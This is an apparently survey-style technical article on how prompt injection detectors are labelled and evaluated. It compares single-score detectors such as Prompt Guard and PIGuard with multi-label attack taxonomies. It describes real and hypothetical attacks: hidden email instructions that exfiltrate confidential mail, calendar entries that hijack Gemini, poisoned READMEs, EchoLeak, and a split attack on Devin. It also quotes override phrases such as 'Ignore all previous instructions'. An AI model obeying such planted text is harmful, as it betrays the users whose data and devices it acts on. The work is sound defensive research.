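# One score or several labels for prompt injection detectors

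## What a prompt injection detector scores

A prompt injection detector reads text on its way into an AI system and estimates whether an attacker has planted instructions in it. Most detectors give one number, from benign to malicious. A detector could instead report several properties separately, such as whether the text contains an instruction, whether the user's request covers that instruction and whether following it would cause harm. The choice starts with how people label example texts, and it affects how often the detector interrupts ordinary work and what people can conclude when it flags a text.

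### Agents, tool outputs and planted instructions

A large language model only produces text. An agent is software that prompts such a model, finds any function call in the reply, runs the function and feeds the result into the next prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term in roughly this way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The functions are the agent's tools, and the text that a tool returns is tool output. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for agents. One of its tasks asks how many appointments the user has on a certain day. The agent calls a calendar tool, then counts and summarises the events that the tool returns. The tool output includes the events' descriptions, and anyone who can send the user an invitation can write one of them.

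The model receives the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message and the tool output as one stream of text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several vendors' documents in a table that ranks these sources by authority. The system prompt is near the top, the user's message is in the middle, and tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. The ranking is a rule for how a model should behave, but language models, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, have no formal way of telling instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that tries to make the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of its intended task.

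In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the system prompt. In an indirect injection, a third party puts instructions somewhere the agent will read them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains instructions in white text that the user cannot see. If the agent follows them, it will forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it drafts any replies. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect attack. Detectors that screen tool outputs are meant to catch indirect injections.

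A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training, to get content that the model's developer trained it to refuse. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as Willison (2024) complained on his weblog. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method, in which untrusted text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a translation tool write code is an injection, even though it breaks no safety rule. A request for forbidden content, sent to a model with no system prompt, is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is nothing to override. An attack can also be both, as when an attacker plants a jailbreak in a web page. A detector trained on data that mixes the two learns to raise its score for either.

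### Where the detector sits and what a flag costs

The detector sits between the tools and the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies a setup in which the detector screens every tool output before it enters the model's context. After a flag, the deployment discards that output or halts the task and refers it to a person. The detector in the AgentDojo experiments instead aborts the agent outright. A component in Pydantic's agent library can replace a risky tool result with a fixed message, and Anthropic's classifiers adjust Claude's behaviour when they identify an attack.

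If the detector misses an attack, the agent may act on it, and a false alarm usually stops the user's task. To measure the effect of false alarms, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attack present, which gave 339 harmless tool outputs. PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a confirmation reading "Password updated." It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs but would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because a task usually involves several tool calls and a single flag is enough to stop it. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that false alarms from a ProtectAI detector significantly reduced the number of tasks their agent could finish.

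The threshold is the score above which the deployment flags a text. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts flagged. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but also lowers the TPR. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the attacks in a set of AgentDojo outputs and flagged a fifth of the benign outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the benign outputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks.

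The base rate is the share of all screened texts that are attacks. It was 42% in that test set. It is far lower on the open web, where Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that turned up over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, and it drops as attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Calibration is how closely scores match actual frequencies. About 80% of the texts that a calibrated detector scores at 0.8 are attacks, and practically none of those it scores at 1.00 should be harmless texts such as password confirmations.

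### Kinds of labelling scheme

A detector learns from labelled examples, and the labels determine what its score measures. A single-score scheme gives each text one value on a scale from benign to malicious. The training labels are often just 0 or 1, and the detector learns to output a number in between. Someone first has to decide what counts as malicious. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, observe that most earlier detection work used "malicious" for inputs that contain an instruction and "benign" for inputs that do not. A detector trained on such labels scores the presence of instructions. They give the example of a grammar-checking tool that returns "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant, which is an instruction but also the help the user asked for.

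Jia and colleagues use a multi-class scheme, which gives each text exactly one of three or more categories. Their categories are misaligned instruction, aligned instruction and no instruction. An aligned instruction is consistent with the higher-ranking instruction, which for a tool output is the user's request. The classifier's three probabilities add up to one, so one can rise only if another falls. This works well enough for a short tool reply but less well for a long installation guide, where nine steps may serve the user's request and an attacker may have added a tenth. Such a guide meets the definition of both instruction categories, so annotators need a further rule for choosing between them.

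A multi-label scheme gives each text a separate yes-or-no label or score for each of several properties, and a text may have any number of them. Damianakis and Psounis label attacks this way, by how the attacker built the text. One of their six classes covers text formatted to look as if it came from a higher-authority channel, and real attacks often belong to several classes at once. Their labels distinguish attacks from one another, but a scheme needs other properties to separate attacks from benign text, and published schemes differ on which ones to use.

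A graded scale built from several questions is easy to confuse with a multi-label scheme. Suppose annotators answer four yes-or-no questions about each text, and the dataset records only the number of yeses, from 0 to 4. The annotators have assigned several labels, but the detector trains on a single score, and a score of 3 doesn't show which answer was no. Labels can also be combined after training. Prompt Guard 1, a detector from Meta, gives separate probabilities for injection and jailbreak, and Meta adds them to get its score for indirect injection.

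### Four texts and four properties

The table below applies four yes-or-no properties to four texts that an agent could receive as tool output. We assume that the user asked for a summary of the article in (b), a summary of the product's reviews in (c), and a list of the day's appointments in (d). We also assume that the quoted phrase in (b) is a demand for private data. We don't specify the user's request in (a).

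| Text | Contains an instruction | Addresses the assistant | Falls outside the user's request | Obeying it would do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A README tells the reader to run a script and delete an old folder | Yes | No | Depends on the request | Depends on the script and the folder |
| (b) A security article quotes an attack phrase | Yes, in a quotation | Yes, in a quotation | Yes | Yes |
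| (c) A product review tells the assistant to recommend an unrelated book | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, or very little |
| (d) A calendar entry tells the assistant to forward the user's file to an outside address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Text (c) is an attack under one common definition and not under another. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes such attacks as tricking an AI into doing something "you did not ask for", and the user did not ask for a book recommendation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a codebase for research on planted instructions, concerns those that cause an agent to take "unintended, harmful actions", and recommending a book is hardly harmful. If a detector has only one label, (c) is therefore benign when that label means harm and an attack when it means "outside the request". Annotators could also disagree about whether (c) is harmful.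 NIST lists recommendations of fraudulent products among the damage an injection can do, and a worthless book at a high price would come close. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing that tells the model always to select it, where the user did ask for a hotel and the attacker only influences which one the model picks.

The disagreement also affects a detector's measured performance. BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, counts instructions to do some harmless, unrelated task as attacks. In Liu's comparison, PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of these attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The next best method caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%. Liu's figures do not show how much of this gap is due to labels, because the form of the training texts also mattered a great deal. But a detector trained to flag only harmful instructions would be correct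 by its own labels to let all of these harmless ones through, and BIPIA would count each as a miss.

Text (b) is harmless, but it has a yes in every column, just as (d) does. Pages like it are common in security writing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an attack email that asks the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system; the original worked in half of the tests. An agent that fetches the article gets the attacker's wording along with the commentary. Annotators could agree to count only instructions that a text gives directly, not those it quotes. Text (b) would then get a no in the first column, and the other questions would no longer apply, but attackers would have a reason to put quotation marks around their instructions. A scheme could also add quotation as a fifth property. Without a rule for quoted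 instructions, two careful annotators will fill in the row for (b) differently.

The README in (a) is the hardest to label, because two of its cells depend on things outside the text. Running the script is part of the job if the user said "set up this project", but not if the user only wanted to know what the project does. Coding agents are commonly asked to set up projects, and they do so by reading the documentation and installing what it lists (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*). Bagmar and Saraf found that an attacker who edits only a README or a similar setup file can redirect the agent to an untrusted source of packages, and that agents miss this almost everywhere. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes a test set of 500 real README files with hostile instructions added by hand among the ordinary commands in the setup or requirements section.

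The user's request doesn't settle the harm cell either, because harm depends on what the script contains and whether anyone still needs the folder. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports a trial in which an agent running Anthropic's Opus model scrolled through a whole README, made the setup script executable and ran it without opening the file. A detector that screened only the README would have had no more information about the script than the agent had.

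If the script in (a) steals passwords and the user only wanted a summary, the README gets three yeses: it contains an instruction, the instruction falls outside the request, and obeying it would do harm. Text (c) also gets three, so a scale that counts yeses gives the same score to a README that leads to password theft and a text that promotes a book.

Attacks like text (d) do work. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates attacks on Google's Gemini assistant through instructions planted in calendar entries. The assistant fetched the entry when the user asked about upcoming meetings. In one version, the user then typed a thank-you, which triggered the attack, and the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. But even (d), which looks like the clear case, depends on the request. If the user wrote the entry as a reminder to send a file to an accountant, and then asked the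 agent to work through the day's reminders, the same words describe a step the user wants. The third and fourth cells then both change from yes to no. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defences, similarly notes that a file update the user requested and a file change an attacker directed can go through the same tool. Its evaluation therefore records separately whether the attack succeeded, whether the user's task got done and which calls changed anything.

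Few detectors receive the user's request. Only one of the fifteen that Liu tested can take it as an input, and that detector's documentation does not describe this use. OpenAI likewise says that filters that classify incoming text often lack the context they need. A detector that receives only the calendar entry in (d), or only the README in (a), can only guess at the third column from the requests that usually accompany such texts.

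## Detectors that give one score

### From labelled texts to a blocked tool output

A single-score detector usually starts as an encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors of numbers rather than a written reply. Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3 is a common choice, and the software companies deepset and ProtectAI both built detectors on it. The developer collects texts, labels each one benign or malicious, and fine-tunes the encoder by training it further to tell the two apart.

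Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, sets out the steps. The encoder condenses the text into one vector, *h*. A small new layer turns *h* into two numbers, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, one for the benign class and one for the malicious class. The probability of the malicious class is

*p* = exp(*z*_mal) / (exp(*z*_ben) + exp(*z*_mal)),

so it depends only on the difference between the two numbers. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. For each malicious text, training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*, and for each benign text it reduces −log(1 − *p*). Akhi's detector then picks the class with the larger number, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

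*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, includes a typical detector deployment for comparison. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's current detector, scores each new tool response against a threshold of 0.5. The system replaces the entire flagged response with a one-line notice that data was omitted. If the calendar entry in text (d) triggered the flag, the agent would also lose the appointments the user had asked about.

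### What "malicious" has meant

Developers have used at least three definitions of "malicious" in their training labels. The broadest, which Jia and colleagues found in most earlier work, is that any instruction in the data makes a text malicious.

Damianakis and Psounis use another definition, which requires an attempt to override trusted instructions. Some developers narrow this to texts that use a recognisable override technique, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

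The last definition depends on harm. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a dataset built from 65 injection "shells" copied from three public benchmarks. A shell is the text that surrounds an attacker's request. A script inserts a harmful request and a harmless one into the same ten shells, and only the harmful version gets the label 1. A harmless request in a shell from AgentDojo is therefore a negative example in this dataset, although a detector trained to find overrides should flag it.

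The table applies these definitions to the four texts from the previous section, with the two forms of the override definition in separate columns.

| Text | Any instruction | Replaces the user's task | Uses override wording | Asks for something harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) README with setup steps | Malicious | Depends on the request | Benign | Depends on the script and the folder |
| (b) Article quoting an attack | Malicious if quotations count | Malicious if quotations count | Depends on the quoted phrase | Malicious if quotations count |
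| (c) Review promoting a book | Malicious | Malicious | Benign | Benign |
| (d) Calendar entry that sends a file away | Malicious | Malicious | Benign | Malicious |

A detector that looks for override wording lets both (c) and (d) through, and the only text it might flag is the harmless article. The answers in the second column change with the user's request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) adds that they can also change with the policies of the system that reads the text. A fixed label on the text alone therefore has to assume one request and one set of policies.

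### Prompt Guard, versions 1 and 2

Meta changed what its label meant between two versions of one detector. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) describes version 1, which sorts texts into benign, injection and jailbreak. The injection class covers "out of place" commands and instructions directed at a language model. Meta's example is an instruction to recommend one product over all others, which is very close to text (c). The jailbreak class covers explicit attempts to override a language model's system prompt or conditioning. An injected text that uses a jailbreaking technique counts only as a jailbreak, so the detector is multi-class in the sense used here, although Meta calls it multi-label.

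Meta separated the two attack classes so that developers could filter user input and third-party content differently. It advised developers to check user input for jailbreaks only, because they usually want to let users phrase requests freely. It recommended filtering web pages and other third-party content for both classes, since such content should contain hardly any text that reads like a prompt.

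In Meta's own tests, version 1 caught 99.5% of injections, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, on texts from the same sources as its training data. On indirect injections from CyberSecEval, a separate benchmark, it caught 71.4% with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, counting either attack label as a catch. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reported far more false alarms. Version 1 caught 97.1% of the attacks in that study but passed only 26.8% of ordinary benign texts, and only 3 of 339 benign texts that contained words common in attacks. Many of these benign texts were everyday questions and requests, and "instructions directed at an LLM" is a fair description of a user's request. If Li and Liu counted the injection label as a flag, some of these false alarms came from using that label on a kind of input for which Meta had advised against it.

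Version 2 came out in April 2025 and labels a text only benign or malicious. Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, explains the removal of the injection label "as a simplification". Meta's *PromptGuard 2* adds that Meta narrowed the model's scope to explicit jailbreaking techniques, so the change did more than merge two classes. Text (c) fitted the old injection class, but it uses no such technique and appears to fall outside the new definition.

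*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents the wider system that Meta built around the detector, and calls version 2 of the detector a "universal jailbreak detector". A separate component checks the agent's reasoning for signs of injection and of a changed goal. The paper describes this component as experimental, but more effective against indirect injections in general than earlier proposals. Meta thus moved part of what the injection label had covered to a component that monitors what the agent is doing.

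*Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, reports a false-positive rate of 3.2% for the detector on texts from Li and Liu's benign set. Version 1 had flagged nearly all of these texts. Liu measured a false-positive rate of at most 0.6% on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo.

Version 2 catches most attacks within its narrower scope but misses many others. Mozilla.ai measured 97% recall on Gandalf, a set of direct attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Version 2 caught 37.3% of indirect attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the larger of the two Version 2 models missed 22% of embedded instructions with harmful wording and 69% of those with harmless wording.

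We can't tell from these figures what the label change alone did, because Meta also expanded the training data, changed the loss function and fixed a weakness in how the model splits text into tokens. Most of the tests also covered only one version. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) compares the two versions directly, on attacks hidden in legal contracts. On one review question, version 1 caught 22.4% of the attacks and the larger version 2 model caught 21.5%. Of 60 clean contracts, version 1 flagged two and version 2 flagged one. Version 2 ranked texts better, with an AUC of 0.790 against 0.698. (AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign text.) Version 2's recall was only slightly lower in this small test, but version 1's was already so low that it had little room to fall.

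Detectors also miss some attacks because the threshold is set too high. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests injections that lie dormant until some condition holds. Version 2 had a higher AUC than PIGuard (0.931 against 0.853), but at the default thresholds it caught 13.6% of attacks and PIGuard caught 35.6%. Version 2's false-positive rate was only 0.08%, which left plenty of room to lower its threshold. Fine-tuning on similar attacks closed most of the gap, but the detector then flagged up to 47% of harmless Wikipedia texts, compared with at most 3% from any other source.

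### How one label invites shortcuts

Training rewards a detector for using any feature that predicts the label. Suppose that 40% of the attacks in a training set contain the word "ignore", and 1% of the benign texts do. Finding the word in a text then multiplies the odds that the text is an attack by 40, so a detector can classify many texts correctly without representing what the writer wants. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state formally when this can happen. Let φ(*x*) be a surface feature of a text *x*, such as a word or a position, and let *z* be the text's label. If φ(*x*) carries much more information about *z* than the text's intent does, the model can minimise its training loss by using φ(*x*).

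They tested this with benign inputs that varied in one surface feature. To test position, they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist injections. One of these models, a version of Llama 3, refused 6% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 90% when they came second. To test vocabulary, they ran separate detectors on 113 benign texts that each contained three attack-related words, then removed the words. The false-positive rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2 and from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI's second detector. The deepset detector flagged 87.6% of the texts with the words and 86.7% without them, so trigger words explain little of its false-positive rate.

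Phrase matching can also perform about as well as a trained detector. The contract study includes a baseline of five text patterns that match phrases such as "disregard previous". The number of injections it detected came within two of the best neural detector's total, with a false-positive rate of 0.29%.

Li and colleagues blame both the attack-or-safe label, which does not encode intent, and the lack of benign training texts that resemble attacks. Their experiments don't separate the two causes, because every defence they tested used a binary label. A multi-label detector could also learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign that a text addresses the assistant, but its developers would be more likely to notice because they could check that label separately. The remedies researchers have tested keep the single label and change the training texts.

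### PIGuard and NotInject

Li and Liu developed the best-known of these remedies, a detector they first released as InjecGuard and later renamed PIGuard for licensing reasons. They illustrate the problem with a programmer's question, "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", which ProtectAI's second detector classified as an injection. Most of that detector's attention weight was on the word "ignore".

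To measure this trigger-word bias, the researchers built NotInject, a set of hard negatives. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign texts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no special link to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around these words, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The set has 339 texts, with 113 each containing one, two and three trigger words.

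For training, Li and Liu pooled 20 public datasets and added 435 generated texts in formats that attackers use but the datasets rarely contained, such as CSV files. This gave 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections. They then applied a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free:

1. Train a detector on the pooled data.
2. Feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token that it flags is evidence of bias.
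3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign texts around random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these texts to the data and train a new detector from scratch.

The table gives their main results as percentages of correct verdicts.

| Detector | NotInject | Ordinary benign texts | Attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 | 41.6 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 | 63.8 |
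| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 | 77.2 |
| PIGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |

The paper's main reported gain, 30.8%, is relative to ProtectAI v2's average, and the absolute difference is just under 20 percentage points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a gain of 30.4% in the conference version.

Li and Liu also measured what each step contributed. Adding the extra file formats raised attack detection from 70.2% to 76.0% but lowered accuracy on NotInject from 75.2% to 64.3%. Retraining with the 1,000 benign texts raised NotInject accuracy to 87.3% without reducing attack detection. When they only fine-tuned the existing detector on those texts, NotInject accuracy was just 68.1%. An older method for suppressing shortcuts reached 86.7% on NotInject, but attack detection fell to 65.5%.

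PIGuard's score on NotInject probably overstates its performance. The same language model wrote both NotInject and the 1,000 texts added to PIGuard's training data, from the same kind of prompt. Unlike the other detectors in the table, PIGuard also did slightly better on NotInject's texts, which are supposed to be hard, than on ordinary benign ones. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard* reports an 8.4% false-positive rate on NotInject and marks that figure with a contamination warning. The fix for trigger words also did not prevent false positives on tool outputs, where Liu found that PIGuard flagged harmless confirmations that contain no such words.

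### A dataset labelled by intent

Akhi's dataset, from November 2026, is meant to remove shortcuts based on position as well as vocabulary. It has 5,441 synthetic prompts, of which 3,433 imitate prompts from an application that processes a document. Each of these combines one of 12 task templates, such as a request for a summary, with one of 48 short documents in quotation marks. The original documents contain no instructions. A script inserts one clause inside the quoted document or after it, and the intent of that clause determines the label.

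A clause that tries to hijack the model, for instance by telling it to reveal its system prompt, is malicious whether it appears inside the document or after it. A benign clause inside the document tells a human reader to do something, such as correct a due date. A benign clause after the document refines the task, for example by asking for a short reply. A rule that labels everything inside the document malicious and everything after it benign gets only 54.4% of these prompts right.

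Benign clauses also use the verbs "ignore", "disregard", "forget" and "override", and a separate group of hard negatives discusses such terms directly, as in a question about ignoring whitespace in code. The README in (a) would count as benign under this scheme because it addresses a human reader, and so would a README in which an attacker had planted a dangerous step for the reader to follow. The intent of each clause that Akhi's script inserts is known, but people labelling real web pages would have to infer it.

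Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on the dataset as a binary classifier. It reached 100% accuracy on a random tenth of the training prompts, which had been held back for testing. About 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a prompt used in training. For the main test, Akhi withheld three types of attack from training: obfuscated text (such as base64 encoding), instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. A classifier that called every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%, and ProtectAI v2, which was not trained on the dataset, scored 93.6%.

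The detector caught every attack of the types it had trained on, but only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. It did not flag any of the 20 hard negatives in the test. It wrongly flagged about a fifth of the instructions to human readers inside documents, although it had trained on differently worded examples of this category. The README in (a) belongs to this category.

Akhi then added 24 obfuscated and split attacks to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of those types and the benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi also tested the detector on encodings and formats that were not in the dataset, each with harmful and harmless versions. Adding the 24 examples raised detection of harmful encoded prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the detector let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Although every label still followed intent, the training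 set contained no harmless encoded texts, so the detector learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack.

The results also transferred poorly to human-written text. On a public test set from deepset, Akhi's detector caught 22.2% of 60 injections, and ProtectAI v2 caught 36.7%. The deepset detector, which had been trained on the other part of the same dataset, caught 98.3%.

### What one score makes easier

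A deployment has to pass a text or stop it, and a single score with a threshold gives that decision directly. A detector that labels four yes-or-no properties can return 16 combinations, and someone has to decide what the system does with each. With a single score, the operator can also respond to complaints about false alarms by changing the threshold.

A single label also makes the most of scarce attack examples. All 15,666 injections in PIGuard's training set train the same output. A multi-class scheme would divide them among attack categories. A multi-label scheme would still use every text to train every output, but a property found in 2% of the injections would have only about 313 positive examples among them. Small groups are also hard to test. Akhi had eight attacks in other languages and treats the results on them as indicative only.

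A single score also makes detectors easier to compare. For *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai converted the output of ten injection detectors to "valid" or "invalid" and compared their precision and recall on BIPIA's emails and tables. Some caught every attack but flagged many benign texts. Sentinel did well on emails but caught only 2% of the attacks in tables. If the detectors had reported several properties, each property would have needed its own comparison, and few of the detectors would have had matching outputs.

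A comparison can be unsound even when the label is shared. PIGuard's precision was 0.79 on emails and 0.88 on tables, but it rose because the table test had twice as many attacks. Both tests used the same benign texts, so the false-positive rate was the same in both, and the figures imply it was about a quarter. Those benign texts were user prompts, not clean emails or tables, so a detector could have scored better just by recognising the format.

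A single score requires much less annotation. Labelling each of PIGuard's 76,755 training texts once takes 76,755 judgements, while labelling four properties would take 307,020, before anyone checks a text twice. Developers can often skip this annotation for a single score, because public datasets already come with a benign-or-malicious label or contain only one of the two kinds. Li and Liu could pool 20 of them for this reason. No comparable collection has labels for all four properties, but a developer who pools existing labels also adopts whatever each dataset's makers meant by "malicious".

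## Schemes that label several properties

Four papers from the second half of 2026 propose labels that record more than whether a text is an injection. Damianakis and Psounis label how the attacker built the text, using a taxonomy called PIAtlas. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an attack into seven components, much as security analysts divide a conventional software exploit. Chang and colleagues describe each attack along nine binary dimensions. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the outcome the attacker wants as incorrect, harmful or both.

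These labels need different information. Chang and colleagues list what a labeller must know for each of their dimensions.

| Dimension | The two values | What a labeller must know |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | The system's trust policy |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | The instruction |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | The instruction, and what the user's view leaves out |
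| Instruction interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation | The instruction, and the reviewer's background |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | The instruction |
| Agent state modification | Leaves the agent's stored state alone or changes it | The instruction, and what the agent retains |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | The instruction and the user's task |
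| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | The instruction, the user's task and the available actions |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | The instruction and the user's task |

The other schemes also mix properties that are visible in the text with properties that depend on the user's request, how the operator has set up the system, or what the agent does later. A detector that receives only the text can score only the properties visible there.

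### Properties visible in the text

PIAtlas has six classes, which divide into 34 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis derived the classes by holding the attacker's request fixed (for example, to send meeting notes to an outside address) and working out what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. Each class has a test that an annotator applies to the text without guessing the writer's intent. A text belongs to every class whose test it passes.

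The table lists the tests in the order annotators apply them. The harmless examples in the last column are hypothetical, because Damianakis and Psounis labelled only records from attack datasets.

| Class | A text passes if it | A harmless text that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | gives an instruction in encoded, split, reworded or translated form | A setup guide with a command in Base64 |
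| Structural spoofing | imitates a trusted part of the conversation, such as a role tag or a tool result | A tutorial on chat formats that shows role tags |
| Output coercion | puts a hard constraint on the response | A note in a software manual to answer only in JSON |
| Scenario framing | tells the model to adopt an identity, a mode or a fictional world | A shared prompt for a role-playing game |
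| Social engineering | gives a claim about the speaker or the world as a reason to comply | A manager's email that asks for a report by noon because a client is waiting |
| Instruction manipulation | gives a command, whether plain or with additions such as an order to ignore earlier instructions | The README in text (a) |

Obfuscation comes first because annotators have to decode a hidden instruction before they can apply the other tests to it. Instruction manipulation comes last because every injection gives an instruction, and a plain command that passes no other test receives only this class. Further rules settle recurring borderline cases, such as a claim of authority, which counts as social engineering in ordinary prose but as structural spoofing when made through a fake system tag.

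Some of McHugh's components describe the same properties under other names. The context-break is text that ends the trusted task or forges the start of a new instruction. Concealment hides the instruction from a person or a filter, or disguises it to get past the model's own safety training. The carrier is the ordinary-looking content around the instruction, and the payload is the attacker's objective. Privilege escalation either gets the model past a refusal or directs how the agent uses permissions it already has. The last two components are the delivery vector, which is how the attack reaches the model, and the return channel, which is how the results reach the attacker.

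One fragment can have several of these labels. A switch into another language can both hide an instruction and mark where it begins, so annotators would label it as concealment and as a context-break. The sentence "Ignore all previous instructions" is both a context-break and part of a payload. Annotators leave a component empty if the attack lacks it. They record each objective in order, since an attacker may first ask which tools exist and then use one to read files.

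Payload labels depend on the attacker's aim, regardless of wording. "Show current customer info" and "pull the active account record" get the same label because the attacker wants the same action from the same tool. McHugh expects analysts to disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins, but reports no test of how often they agree.

Both schemes label EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025. The attacker sent an email with instructions worded as routine steps for its human recipient, with no mention of AI. Damianakis and Psounis label the attack as instruction manipulation, and also as social engineering because the email tells the recipient not to mention it, citing "compliance". McHugh records the email as the carrier and its structural separators as the context-break. The privilege escalation is the use of access that Copilot already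 had, which no one could identify from the email alone.

The schemes also differ on what counts as hiding. If an attacker puts an instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display, McHugh labels it as concealment. Damianakis and Psounis treat it as delivery, which their taxonomy doesn't cover, because the model still receives ordinary text. A developer would have to relabel such cases before combining datasets labelled under the two schemes.

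Three of the nine dimensions in Chang and colleagues' scheme also belong here: conditionality, interpretability and fragmentation. Fragmentation is hard to label because the labeller needs every part of the attack. A demonstration against Devin, a coding agent, split the attack in half across two web pages. A detector that screens each tool output separately would process one instruction at a time, and each might look harmless.

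### How often attacks combine classes, and how reliable the labels are

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people repeatedly attacked a defended email assistant. The median benchmark template has two classes and three techniques. Of the benchmark templates, 38.3% have a single class, and none has more than five. Under a multi-class scheme with the same six classes, annotators would have had to drop at least one correct label from more than 60% of these templates. In the contest data, 4.0% of templates have a single class.

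The classes are unevenly distributed. Instruction manipulation appears in 99.2% of the benchmark templates, structural spoofing in 35.3% and obfuscation in only 5.4% (about 250 templates). Obfuscation appears in 68.7% of the contest data. A developer who used only the benchmarks would therefore have few examples of obfuscation, although people attacking a live defence use it often.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned these labels and quoted the words that justified each one. To check the labels, one of the two authors labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's answers or the source of each template. The comparison uses micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels. Let *P* be the share of the model's labels that the author also gave, and *R* the share of the author's labels that the model also gave. Then

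F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For the classes, *P* was 0.96 and *R* was 0.99, which gives 0.97. For the techniques, micro-F1 was 0.92.

Partly correct answers raise micro-F1, so it can be high even when many texts have at least one wrong label. The model and the author assigned exactly the same classes to 87.3% of the templates, but exactly the same techniques to only 56%. The model also assigned some classes more often than the author did. Correcting for this lowers the share of contest templates with social engineering from 66.6% to 59.3%.

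With only one human annotator, the check measures how well the model follows that person's reading of the rules. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they can't say whether two people would agree. The check also contains no ordinary web pages or emails, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often the tests would find spoofing or social engineering in benign text.

The model labelled templates in which a placeholder stood for the attacker's request, so the labels did not depend on whether the attacker wanted a joke or a password. This suits a taxonomy of how attackers build their texts, but the labels contain no direct information about harm.

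### Properties that depend on the user's request

Topic relation, intended effect and original-task completion all depend on how the planted instruction relates to the task the user authorised. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of an invoice. A planted instruction to report the total as $50 instead of $500 is on-topic and changes only the content of the answer, while one to pay the invoice adds an action the user did not request. In their example for original-task completion, a user asks the agent to send a report to a supervisor. An attacker disrupts the task by having the report sent only to an outside address, but preserves it by having the report sent to the supervisor as well.

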